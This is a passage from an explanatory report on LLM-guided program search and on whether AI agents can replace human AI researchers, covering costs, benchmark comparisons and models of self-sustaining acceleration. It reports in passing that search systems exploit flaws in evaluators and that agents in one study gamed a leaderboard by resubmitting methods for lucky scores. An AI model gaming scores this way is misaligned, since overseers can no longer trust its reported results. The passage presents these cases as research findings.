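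The teams would also need to work towards models of different sizes. If a team preparing a larger model needs more compute to make equal progress, the right input to count is near-frontier experiments; otherwise, it is raw compute. The trial would have to last long enough for people to change how they work, or it would measure only the short-run σ, which Davidson expects to be lower.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that all this would be expensive and suggest replacing some of the human labour with AI systems. Their cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. With γ at 0.5, doubling only the compute should raise progress by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 47% if it is 2.58, so the managers' guesses would have to be accurate to within a few percentage points to distinguish these cases. Asking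 what they would do with a hundred times the compute and no new staff would distinguish the theories much better, but few managers have any experience relevant to that question.

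## Does search work better when a language model proposes the candidates?

AutoML-Zero and the search that produced Lion changed programs at random, whereas a language model trained on a lot of code can suggest changes that a programmer might try. Google DeepMind's FunSearch used this idea in 2023 to evolve short functions for mathematical problems. Google DeepMind (2025) calls FunSearch the first demonstration that language models could help discover new, provably correct results on an open scientific problem. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, works on much longer programs and has sped up some of the software that trains Google's own AI.

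### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that an engineer has to supply two things. One is a complete starting program, which can be very crude, with marks around the parts that the system may change. The other is an evaluator, a piece of code that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a program from its database to modify, and a few others as inspiration.
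2. It puts them in a prompt with their scores, instructions and any background the engineer has provided, such as equations or papers.
3. A language model responds with edits, each consisting of a block of code to find and the code that should replace it.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program, starting with easy tests and dropping weak candidates before the expensive ones.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores.

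If AlphaEvolve always modified the best program so far, it could get stuck on one kind of solution, so its database maintains several separate populations and keeps good programs of different types. It also uses two language models, a fast one (Gemini 2.0 Flash) for most suggestions and a slower, stronger one (Gemini 2.0 Pro) for occasional better ones.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the process with a program that trains an image classifier. Because the network has only three main blocks, the language model adds more. It also replaces the optimiser Adam with AdamW, a later variant, with the explanation that AdamW is generally better. The model suggests this replacement because people had already compared the two optimisers and written about the results, whereas a random mutation could make it only by luck.

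| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it can change | One function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to test a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many AI chips at once |
| Candidates it needs | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of a better language model | None | Better results |

AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Since 1969, the best method that also extends to larger matrices had needed 49. AlphaEvolve found the new method by using 15 successive mutations to improve a program that searches for such methods.

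### What it did for Google's AI

AlphaEvolve's most direct contribution to AI was a faster kernel, a small program that performs one heavy operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's language model, and splits them into blocks that suit the chip's memory. AlphaEvolve rewrote the engineers' rule for choosing the block sizes, and the evaluator timed each version on real chips. Since the rule affects only the block sizes, a bad version could slow the kernel but not make its answers wrong.

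The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Novikov and colleagues add that the work took days of automated experiments instead of months of engineering.

These two percentages imply that the kernel had taken about 5% of the training time, so no speedup of the kernel could have saved more than that. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it improves by 1% about every three days. Still, on a training run that costs $400 million, about Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, a 1% saving is $4 million, or a year's pay for twelve researchers at the median given earlier.

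AlphaEvolve also sped up a version of FlashAttention, which language models use when they run, by 32%, and simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips. For Google's data centres, it found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines. If *c* and *m* are the shares of a machine's free processing power and free memory that a job would use, the machine's score is:

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

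The job goes to the machine with the highest score, usually one that has plenty of room and where the job would use similar shares of both resources. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing power in Google's fleet, and engineers can check the rule by reading it. Google Cloud now offers AlphaEvolve to customers.

Google could use these improvements to train the next Gemini, which could then power a better AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues call the gains from this loop moderate so far, and each cycle takes months.

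### Why a better proposer saves compute

A language model reduces the number of candidates in the search-cost formula. If a share *p* of the proposed candidates is good enough, a search needs about 1/*p* of them to find one, so:

total cost ≈ (1/*p*) × (evaluation cost + cost of writing one candidate)

If a language model would write a particular 1,000-bit program once in a thousand attempts, finding that program with the model is only about as hard as guessing ten bits. Levin suspected that the brain has an inner language in which good ideas have short expressions, and the model is a rough substitute for that language.

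FunSearch needed millions of candidates and AlphaEvolve needs thousands. The reduction is also about ten bits, or a factor of a thousand, although the two systems differ in more than their language models. With fewer candidates, a project can spend more compute testing each one. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 compute-hours per candidate feasible. If these were H100-hours at $3 each, testing a thousand candidates would cost $300,000, and testing a million would cost $300 million.

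Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *From Memorization to Creativity*, increased *p* by retraining a small language model on its own successes. The model wrote image classifiers, and the team trained each one for one pass through the CIFAR-10 photographs. The share of trained networks that reached 40% accuracy rose from 2.0% in the first round to 96.8% in the eighteenth, so the number of trials per success fell from about 49 to about one. There was no further improvement after that. The target was also easy, since simple hand-designed networks score 35 to 45% on the same test. Khalid and colleagues don't claim that their networks would beat human designs after full training.

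### Language models as network designers

In July 2025, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* made a much bolder claim. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) have since renamed the paper *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. Their system, ASI-ARCH, designs linear attention, an alternative to the attention in a standard Transformer that needs less computation. A Transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Linear attention uses a memory of fixed size, so the work only doubles.

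ASI-ARCH started from DeltaNet, a human design, and had language models propose new layouts, write the code, fix bugs and analyse the results. It ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet and passed other checks. Xu and colleagues tested about 150 of these at 340 million parameters, called 105 of them state of the art, and trained the best five at 1.3 billion. The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $60,000 at $3 an hour.

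The best design beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 points across 14 tests, while Mamba2, a strong human design, beat it by 0.34. Xu and colleagues emphasise that their gain is nearly three times as large. But eight of those tests had also guided the search. The best design beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points on those eight and by only 0.25 on the other six. Gains this small could also be partly noise. A single set of yes-or-no questions lowered the average of Gated DeltaNet, another human design, by 0.47 points relative to DeltaNet's.

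Xu and colleagues also found that the number of record designs grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments, and concluded that breakthroughs grow steadily with compute. But any search that passes a fixed test at a steady rate will produce a straight line, even if the hundredth design is no better than the first. The line alone therefore doesn't show that the search converted compute directly into discoveries, which blind search never did. Three-quarters of the first experiments beat DeltaNet, which is also suspicious. Either the language models were excellent designers, or DeltaNet was easy to improve on at that size.

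A more recent search ran far fewer but much larger experiments. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, set up sixteen copies of GPT-6 Astra as researchers from different fields, such as dynamical systems and Bayesian filtering. These AI researchers had 80 attempts between them. Each attempt could train a model of 150 million parameters on about 15 billion tokens, which takes about a hundred times as much arithmetic as one of ASI-ARCH's small experiments. At 1.3 billion parameters, the best design beat GDN2, the human design the search started from, in every test category.

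All 80 attempts should have taken at most about 10^21 FLOP, or $2,000 at the price worked out earlier, plus the fees for GPT-6 Astra. The actual cost was probably much higher, because training small models uses chips inefficiently. By the same calculation, ASI-ARCH's small experiments should have cost about $400, but they took about 10,000 GPU-hours, or $30,000.

Yu, Jiu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoTreeNAD*, gave their system no starting design and no list of options to choose from. One language model proposes a network and another writes the code. The system arranges the networks in a tree, where each network's children are modified versions of it. To choose what to modify next, it starts at the root and keeps moving to the most promising child until it reaches a network with room for another child. It rates each child by the average score of the best networks in that child's branch, so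 some bad networks don't lower the rating of a promising branch.

EvoTreeNAD's networks misclassified 2.05% of the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 3.65% for Zoph and Le's earlier networks, though the training procedures also differed. In a controlled comparison, the family tree did better than asking the language model for networks directly or always developing the best network from the latest batch.

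EvoTreeNAD and AutoML-Zero both started from nothing, but in very different senses. AutoML-Zero had to discover gradient descent by mutation, whereas a language model's training data includes thousands of descriptions of it. In EvoTreeNAD, Yu and colleagues also fixed the task, the data, the training procedure and the way of scoring networks.

### Is it the search or the setup?

These systems have a language model, a method for choosing what to modify, a prompt, and an evaluator. Any of these parts could account for the results.

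In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested how much the selection method matters. They compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate open system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had tackled, spending $20 per method on each problem. The first method asked a language model for many independent programs and kept the best. The second showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, regardless of their scores. The first matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the second did so on six.

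The six-to-three result suggests that much of the added complexity helps little at this budget. It isn't strong evidence that the simple method is better, because ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open system, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

Gideoni and colleagues found that how people set up the problem mattered much more. On one task, lowering a mathematical bound that stood at 0.3523, AlphaEvolve and all three of the team's methods reached 0.3521. The team then rewrote the problem to make it easier to optimise and allow more kinds of solution, and every method reached 0.3482 for the same $20. The human rewrite lowered the bound about twenty times as much as the search had. Expert hints also seemed to help. ShinkaEvolve matched its published result for packing circles into a square in all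 three runs with them in the prompt, but in only one of three without them.

But repeated sampling has limits. One of the nine problems is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in eleven dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record, while both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, but it also did worse on this problem when Novikov and colleagues kept giving the language model the original program instead of its improved versions. Good solutions to such problems seem to need many small improvements, which selection preserves.

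Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *EvoX* that selection matters but no single strategy works everywhere. EvoX has a second loop that evolves the search strategy. A strategy determines which programs to modify, which to show as inspiration, and whether to ask for a small adjustment or a new approach. When the best score stops rising, a language model writes a new strategy based on how earlier ones performed.

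EvoX beat other open systems on most of nearly 200 tasks with a budget of 100 candidates each. On 172 programming problems, its median score was 75.5, compared with 56.2 for the best of the others. But its advantage in mathematics was tiny. It scored 2.636 at packing circles, and Gideoni and colleagues' simple method had scored 2.6359, which rounds to the same number. A better strategy may help more when progress requires a different kind of program rather than small adjustments. People still decided how long to wait before changing the strategy and how to measure its success.

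The results of the search clearly depend on which language model proposes the candidates. AlphaEvolve did worse with only a small model. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models in the same search loop on eight tasks, such as finding short routes between cities, and collected about 72,000 candidate solutions. Models that did well without search usually did well with it too, but some that started out equal finished with very different results. The models that did best with search made frequent small improvements to good solutions. More original suggestions didn't improve results overall, and helped only when they stayed close to solutions that already worked.

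Zhang and colleagues found that how often a model improved on its best solution explained about twice as much of the variation in final scores as its initial ability did. This is partly circular, because a run that keeps improving will finish well. The researchers also tested mixtures of models, and the results changed as they had predicted. The models were from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

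### Compute or inherited knowledge?

These successes could mean that compute is now replacing designers. People no longer have to write the rules for mutating a program, and EvoX automates part of the search strategy. At Google, days of computation produced a better result than engineers had achieved in months. Researchers can also generate more candidates by using more compute, without hiring anyone.

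Search needs fewer candidates when a language model proposes them, largely because the model has learned from code and papers that people wrote. Compute explains less of the difference. AutoML-Zero, which didn't use a language model, tested thousands of programs a second but mostly rediscovered known methods. AlphaEvolve uses one and needs only thousands of candidates in total to improve on expert work.

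Some systems add more human knowledge directly. ASI-ARCH had a library of about 150 notes from roughly 100 research papers, and *ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes a system that starts with a similar library. When Xu and colleagues asked a language model to trace the ideas in ASI-ARCH's designs, it attributed 51.7% of them to the library. That figure depends on the language model's judgement, and it excludes human ideas that the model that proposed the designs had already learned in training.

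Without their disciplinary backgrounds, the sixteen AI researchers made less progress and their search stalled early. All sixteen were the same language model, so the backgrounds may have helped mainly by bringing out different parts of what it had already learned.

The same pattern appears in chip design. *Agentic Architect* (Kypriotis, Moiras and colleagues, 2026) used a similar loop to design prefetchers, circuits that fetch data before a program needs it. Processors ran up to 6.7% faster with the best one than with the strongest published design tested. That prefetcher mostly combined established mechanisms in new ways.

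New combinations of known parts can still be real discoveries. Gideoni and colleagues note that their language models' training data ended several months before the AlphaEvolve paper came out, so the models couldn't have memorised its answers. Inherited knowledge seems to guide the search, and compute carries it out. To find out how much each contributes, someone could train a language model only on text from before 2017 and count how many attempts it needs to invent the Transformer. If it needed only a modest number, compute would look much more capable of replacing designers than it does now.

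People also still choose the problem, the evaluator and the budget, and this can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Outside mathematicians, including Terence Tao, suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries and advised on how to formulate them.

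Designing an evaluator is difficult because the search will exploit any mistake in it. Kypriotis and colleagues had to limit the size and power use of their circuits, since otherwise the search could make them faster simply by adding hardware. Xu and colleagues had to prevent their networks from accessing the words they were supposed to predict. Xu and colleagues also based a third of each design's score on a language model's assessment, which automates some of the judging but makes the score harder to trust.

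Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator. An evaluator can time a kernel in moments, but the value of a new kind of network may not show up until someone trains a large one. A search that scored only small models would have badly underestimated the Transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grew with scale in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

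## Can compute now buy the work of AI researchers?

AlphaEvolve's language models write candidate programs, but people choose the problem and build the evaluator. An AI agent, a language model that works in a loop with tools, can do more of the research, including choosing experiments. Laboratories pay for the inference compute an agent uses, so they can compare it with a researcher by results, time and cost.

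### The hourly rate

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Toby Ord proposes comparing prices by dividing the cost of running an agent on a task by the hours a skilled person would need. If a person would need two hours and running the agent costs $26, the agent costs $13 an hour, however long it takes.

The hourly cost depends heavily on how hard the task is for the model. Ord estimated that xAI's Grok 4 cost about 40 cents an hour on the tasks where it was cheapest and $13 an hour near the limit of its ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, more than a person would charge, and failed half of them. Ord saw moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the most advanced work is rising exponentially.

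Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, came to the opposite conclusion. It compared the cost of agents with the cost of people on the same tasks and found that the ratio had not risen from one leading model to the next. Even when the analysis capped an agent's spending at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models could complete doubled about every three months. For a person who earns $150 an hour, that cap is less than $5 per hour of their work. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a related essay by Ord, adds that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast, so a task that is barely possible and very expensive this year may be cheap next year.

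### Agents and experts on the same problems

In 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published RE-Bench, an early comparison of AI agents and human experts on seven engineering problems in machine learning. With two hours for each attempt, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the agents.

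Agents can now compete with people over longer periods. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the 2026 system cards (developers' reports on a model's abilities and risks) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models generally did better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they solved few complex debugging problems. One likely reason is that optimisation problems give partial credit, while debugging problems often give none until the bug is fixed.

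In a July note, METR (2026) tried to measure the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement and beyond which people are the better buy. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed error as fast as possible on eight H100s. In two years, contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. From interviews with two of the most prolific contestants, METR estimated that cutting the time by another 1% takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

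METR then gave agents up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. People would have needed around $3,750 and $2,500 to achieve the same speedups. The horizons were $3,300 and $2,300, so the agents were better value than people below those budgets and worse above them. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

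Running the same agent again would not have fixed this. METR compares agents to apple pickers who can reach only the lower branches. They clear those quickly, and a second picker of the same height finds nothing left within reach. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to adopt, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs".

The dollar figures are uncertain. If a 1% gain costs people $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. Experiments took up 70 to 90% of the agents' spending, partly because each agent had 32 chips constantly available and used them wastefully. METR thinks a less wasteful setup would reduce the cost but probably not raise the best speed-up. The Decoder noted that the test omitted newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, a few thousand dollars' worth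 of work is much less than the $250,000 of human effort that METR estimates has gone into the contest.

### Twenty-eight researchers against a leaderboard

The most favourable result for agents comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley. The agents had to train small open models to stop ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving users, agreeing with users' mistakes and obeying disguised harmful requests.

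Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each copy read a literature survey, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained a model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score based on three to five tests. The copies shared their results through a forum and a leaderboard. A method failed if it damaged the model's general abilities, and the copies were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. On all ten problems, the top method also improved the model on another test that the copies had never seen.

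For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. Each had up to eight hours. Chen and colleagues turned the ideas into code and scored them in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in inference, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $130, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. Chips at $3 an hour would add about $100 to the agents' cost.

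But the comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted one idea and never saw a score, while the agents could keep improving their methods. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes it look better than it is. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both improved the model and left its general abilities intact, so the agents had little to beat.

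In a second, more informative comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas didn't help. But all the runs began with a review of the literature, so the agents still had human knowledge to draw on. On the problem of agreeing with users, 98% of the agents' methods used the same approach, which built on a published one. When the team removed the literature review, the agents achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement instead of 29.4%, although this was a single run.

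The team also ran a test closer to a laboratory's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for a stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had received only the first stage of alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on an automated audit. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

### Two rejected papers

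Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Opus 4.8 two research questions that came without a score. Each was the main question of a finished but unpublished paper, so the agent could not look up the answer. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables can detect that new data differ from its training data. The team then asked researchers who wrote the original papers to review the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

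For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for inference, time on rented chips and access to the web. It did all the engineering, including repairing crashed servers, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix. The reviewers were impressed by its reading of the literature and thought its first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, but they scored the papers two and one out of six, both clear rejections.

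The agent was bad at deciding what to do when an idea failed. In the first project, it planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. In the second, it abandoned six approaches within fourteen hours, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no method of that kind would work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a huge leap from a few failed attempts. The agent could also consult an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims.

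More money would probably not have helped, because both projects ended with over half of the $3,000 unspent. When the team repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used up its budget in just over two days and failed in similar ways, though it found more realistic data.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had done the work, and they may have preferred their own approach because they had answered the same questions themselves. But the scores were so low that this preference is unlikely to explain them. The reviewers had also spent months on their papers and used far more chip time than the AI. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its ability to do frontier AI research.

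Both studies used Opus 4.8, so a difference in models can't explain why one went well and the other badly. Chen and colleagues' comparison favored the agents because their human researchers got no feedback, while the other study favored the humans, who had far more time than the agent. Even so, the agents seem to use scores well but criticism poorly. Compute can buy a lot of research on problems where somebody has already decided what counts as better.

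### What the laboratories report

Laboratories can see much more of their agents' work than outsiders can, but their published measures are hard to interpret. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Claude's share of the work may also differ from its share of the progress, since the tasks that are easiest to hand over may be the least important.

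The same month, OpenAI announced in a post called *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

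Cunningham and colleagues also quote a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less and can't keep growing at that rate. Outsiders don't know whether it is now 5% or 50%. The increase suggests that OpenAI thinks the agents' work is worth the chips, which it could have used for experiments, but it doesn't measure how much the agents achieve.

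Estimates of how much AI helps researchers come mostly from asking the people who use it. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, people at Anthropic reported getting about four times as much done with AI. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers gave a range of 1.4 to 2 times. Such answers can be badly wrong. In a 2025 experiment by METR, AI made experienced programmers slower, although they believed it had made them faster.

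### Would the progress sustain itself?

If agents help build better agents, AI progress might keep accelerating even if laboratories stopped adding researchers and training compute. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. To see how close it is, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. On this index, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

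Past data suggest that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. Research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that doubling effort has been enough to double efficiency. Progress can therefore sustain itself if 4.5 extra points of capability double research effort, which requires each point to raise effort by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI tools. If Anthropic's staff now get four times as much done, each point has raised their output by about 9%, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about four. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain from each point is increasing.

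Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. The fourfold gain applies to people's work, but research effort also depends on compute. If people contribute 45% of the effort, which is the share of OpenAI's 2025 research budget that did not go to Microsoft, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 1, the gain per point falls to about 4%. But if all of the fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each added 19%, which is above the threshold.

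The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues assumed a threefold improvement each year. The threshold drops to about 7% with the highest estimate they list, tenfold, and the 9% estimate would already exceed it. The threshold rises to about 42% with the lowest, 1.5-fold.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a more detailed model in which research consists of many tasks and AI can do only some of them. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of one holds back the rest. AI can improve by becoming able to do a larger share of the tasks, or by getting more work out of each chip on the tasks it can already do.

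Suppose AI can do a share *a* of research tasks in unlimited quantity, and people put all their effort into the rest. Research effort can then reach at most 1/(1 − *a*)^(1/(1−σ)) times what people would produce alone. Here σ measures how easily one task can replace another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61.

| Share of research tasks AI can do | Largest possible research effort |
|---|---|
| 25% | 2.1× |
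| 50% | 5.9× |
| 90% | 370× |
| 99% | 130,000× |

AI research can speed up enormously even if people always have to do one task in ten, provided there are enough agents to do the other nine. With a fixed number of chips, laboratories can run more agents only by making them more efficient. If agents only become more capable, the same chips have to cover more tasks. Acceleration therefore requires agents to become both more capable and more efficient, and neither improvement can make up for a lack of the other.

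Tadepalli estimated how many times capability and efficiency each double when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates only if both figures are above one. He got 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). When he repeatedly drew the uncertain inputs at random, progress kept accelerating in 49% of cases. The rate of efficiency progress affected this result more than all the other inputs combined. Progress never kept accelerating in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

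This model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, so 49% may be too high. Tadepalli also estimated capability from the length of software and research tasks that AI models can complete. Kirgis and colleagues' agents handled days of engineering but not the judgement the research required, so task length may overstate the share of research an agent can do.

### Taste, experiments and checking

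The judgement those agents lacked is often called research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth the effort. Tadepalli points out that in standard economic models, more researchers can make up for a lack of taste, so enough first-year students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. If he is right, paying for more copies of an agent without taste will not help much either.

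However, agents may be acquiring taste. Anthropic has compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude models from 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But making a single good decision is easier than carrying out a whole project. The agents whose papers the reviewers rejected started with sensible ideas but went wrong over the following days.

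Taste also matters less when experiments are cheap. In Chen and colleagues' study, the agents made about 150 attempts for each success, which took about 75 chip-hours, or around $225 at $3 an hour. At the scale of the Chinchilla experiments, 150 attempts would cost about $32 million, and a laboratory would want someone to rule out most of them first. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which experiments will succeed, which would automate part of taste. Researchers still need ideas when experiments are cheap, though. A NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes, yet one contestant METR interviewed said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

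Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are quick to test, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with new kinds of network. This could produce a burst of progress that soon fades. For example, if training has two stages that use equal compute and AI agents can improve only one, they can cut the total by at most half.

Somebody also has to check the results, even when there is a score. For each claimed improvement, METR reran the solution at least 40 times. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance.

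Checking is much harder without a score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated alignment research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Careful review is also expensive. Kirgis and colleagues say grading takes experts days. Two eight-hour days at $150 an hour cost $2,400, not far below the agent's entire inference budget for a project. At that rate, a laboratory running a thousand such projects a week would need about 400 experts reviewing results full time.

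AI reviewers could make evaluating research much cheaper, and if they were reliable, developers could also use their verdicts to train better research agents. But Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell how accurate their AI reviewers were, because both of the agents' papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. The most lenient reviewer recommended accepting some early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.
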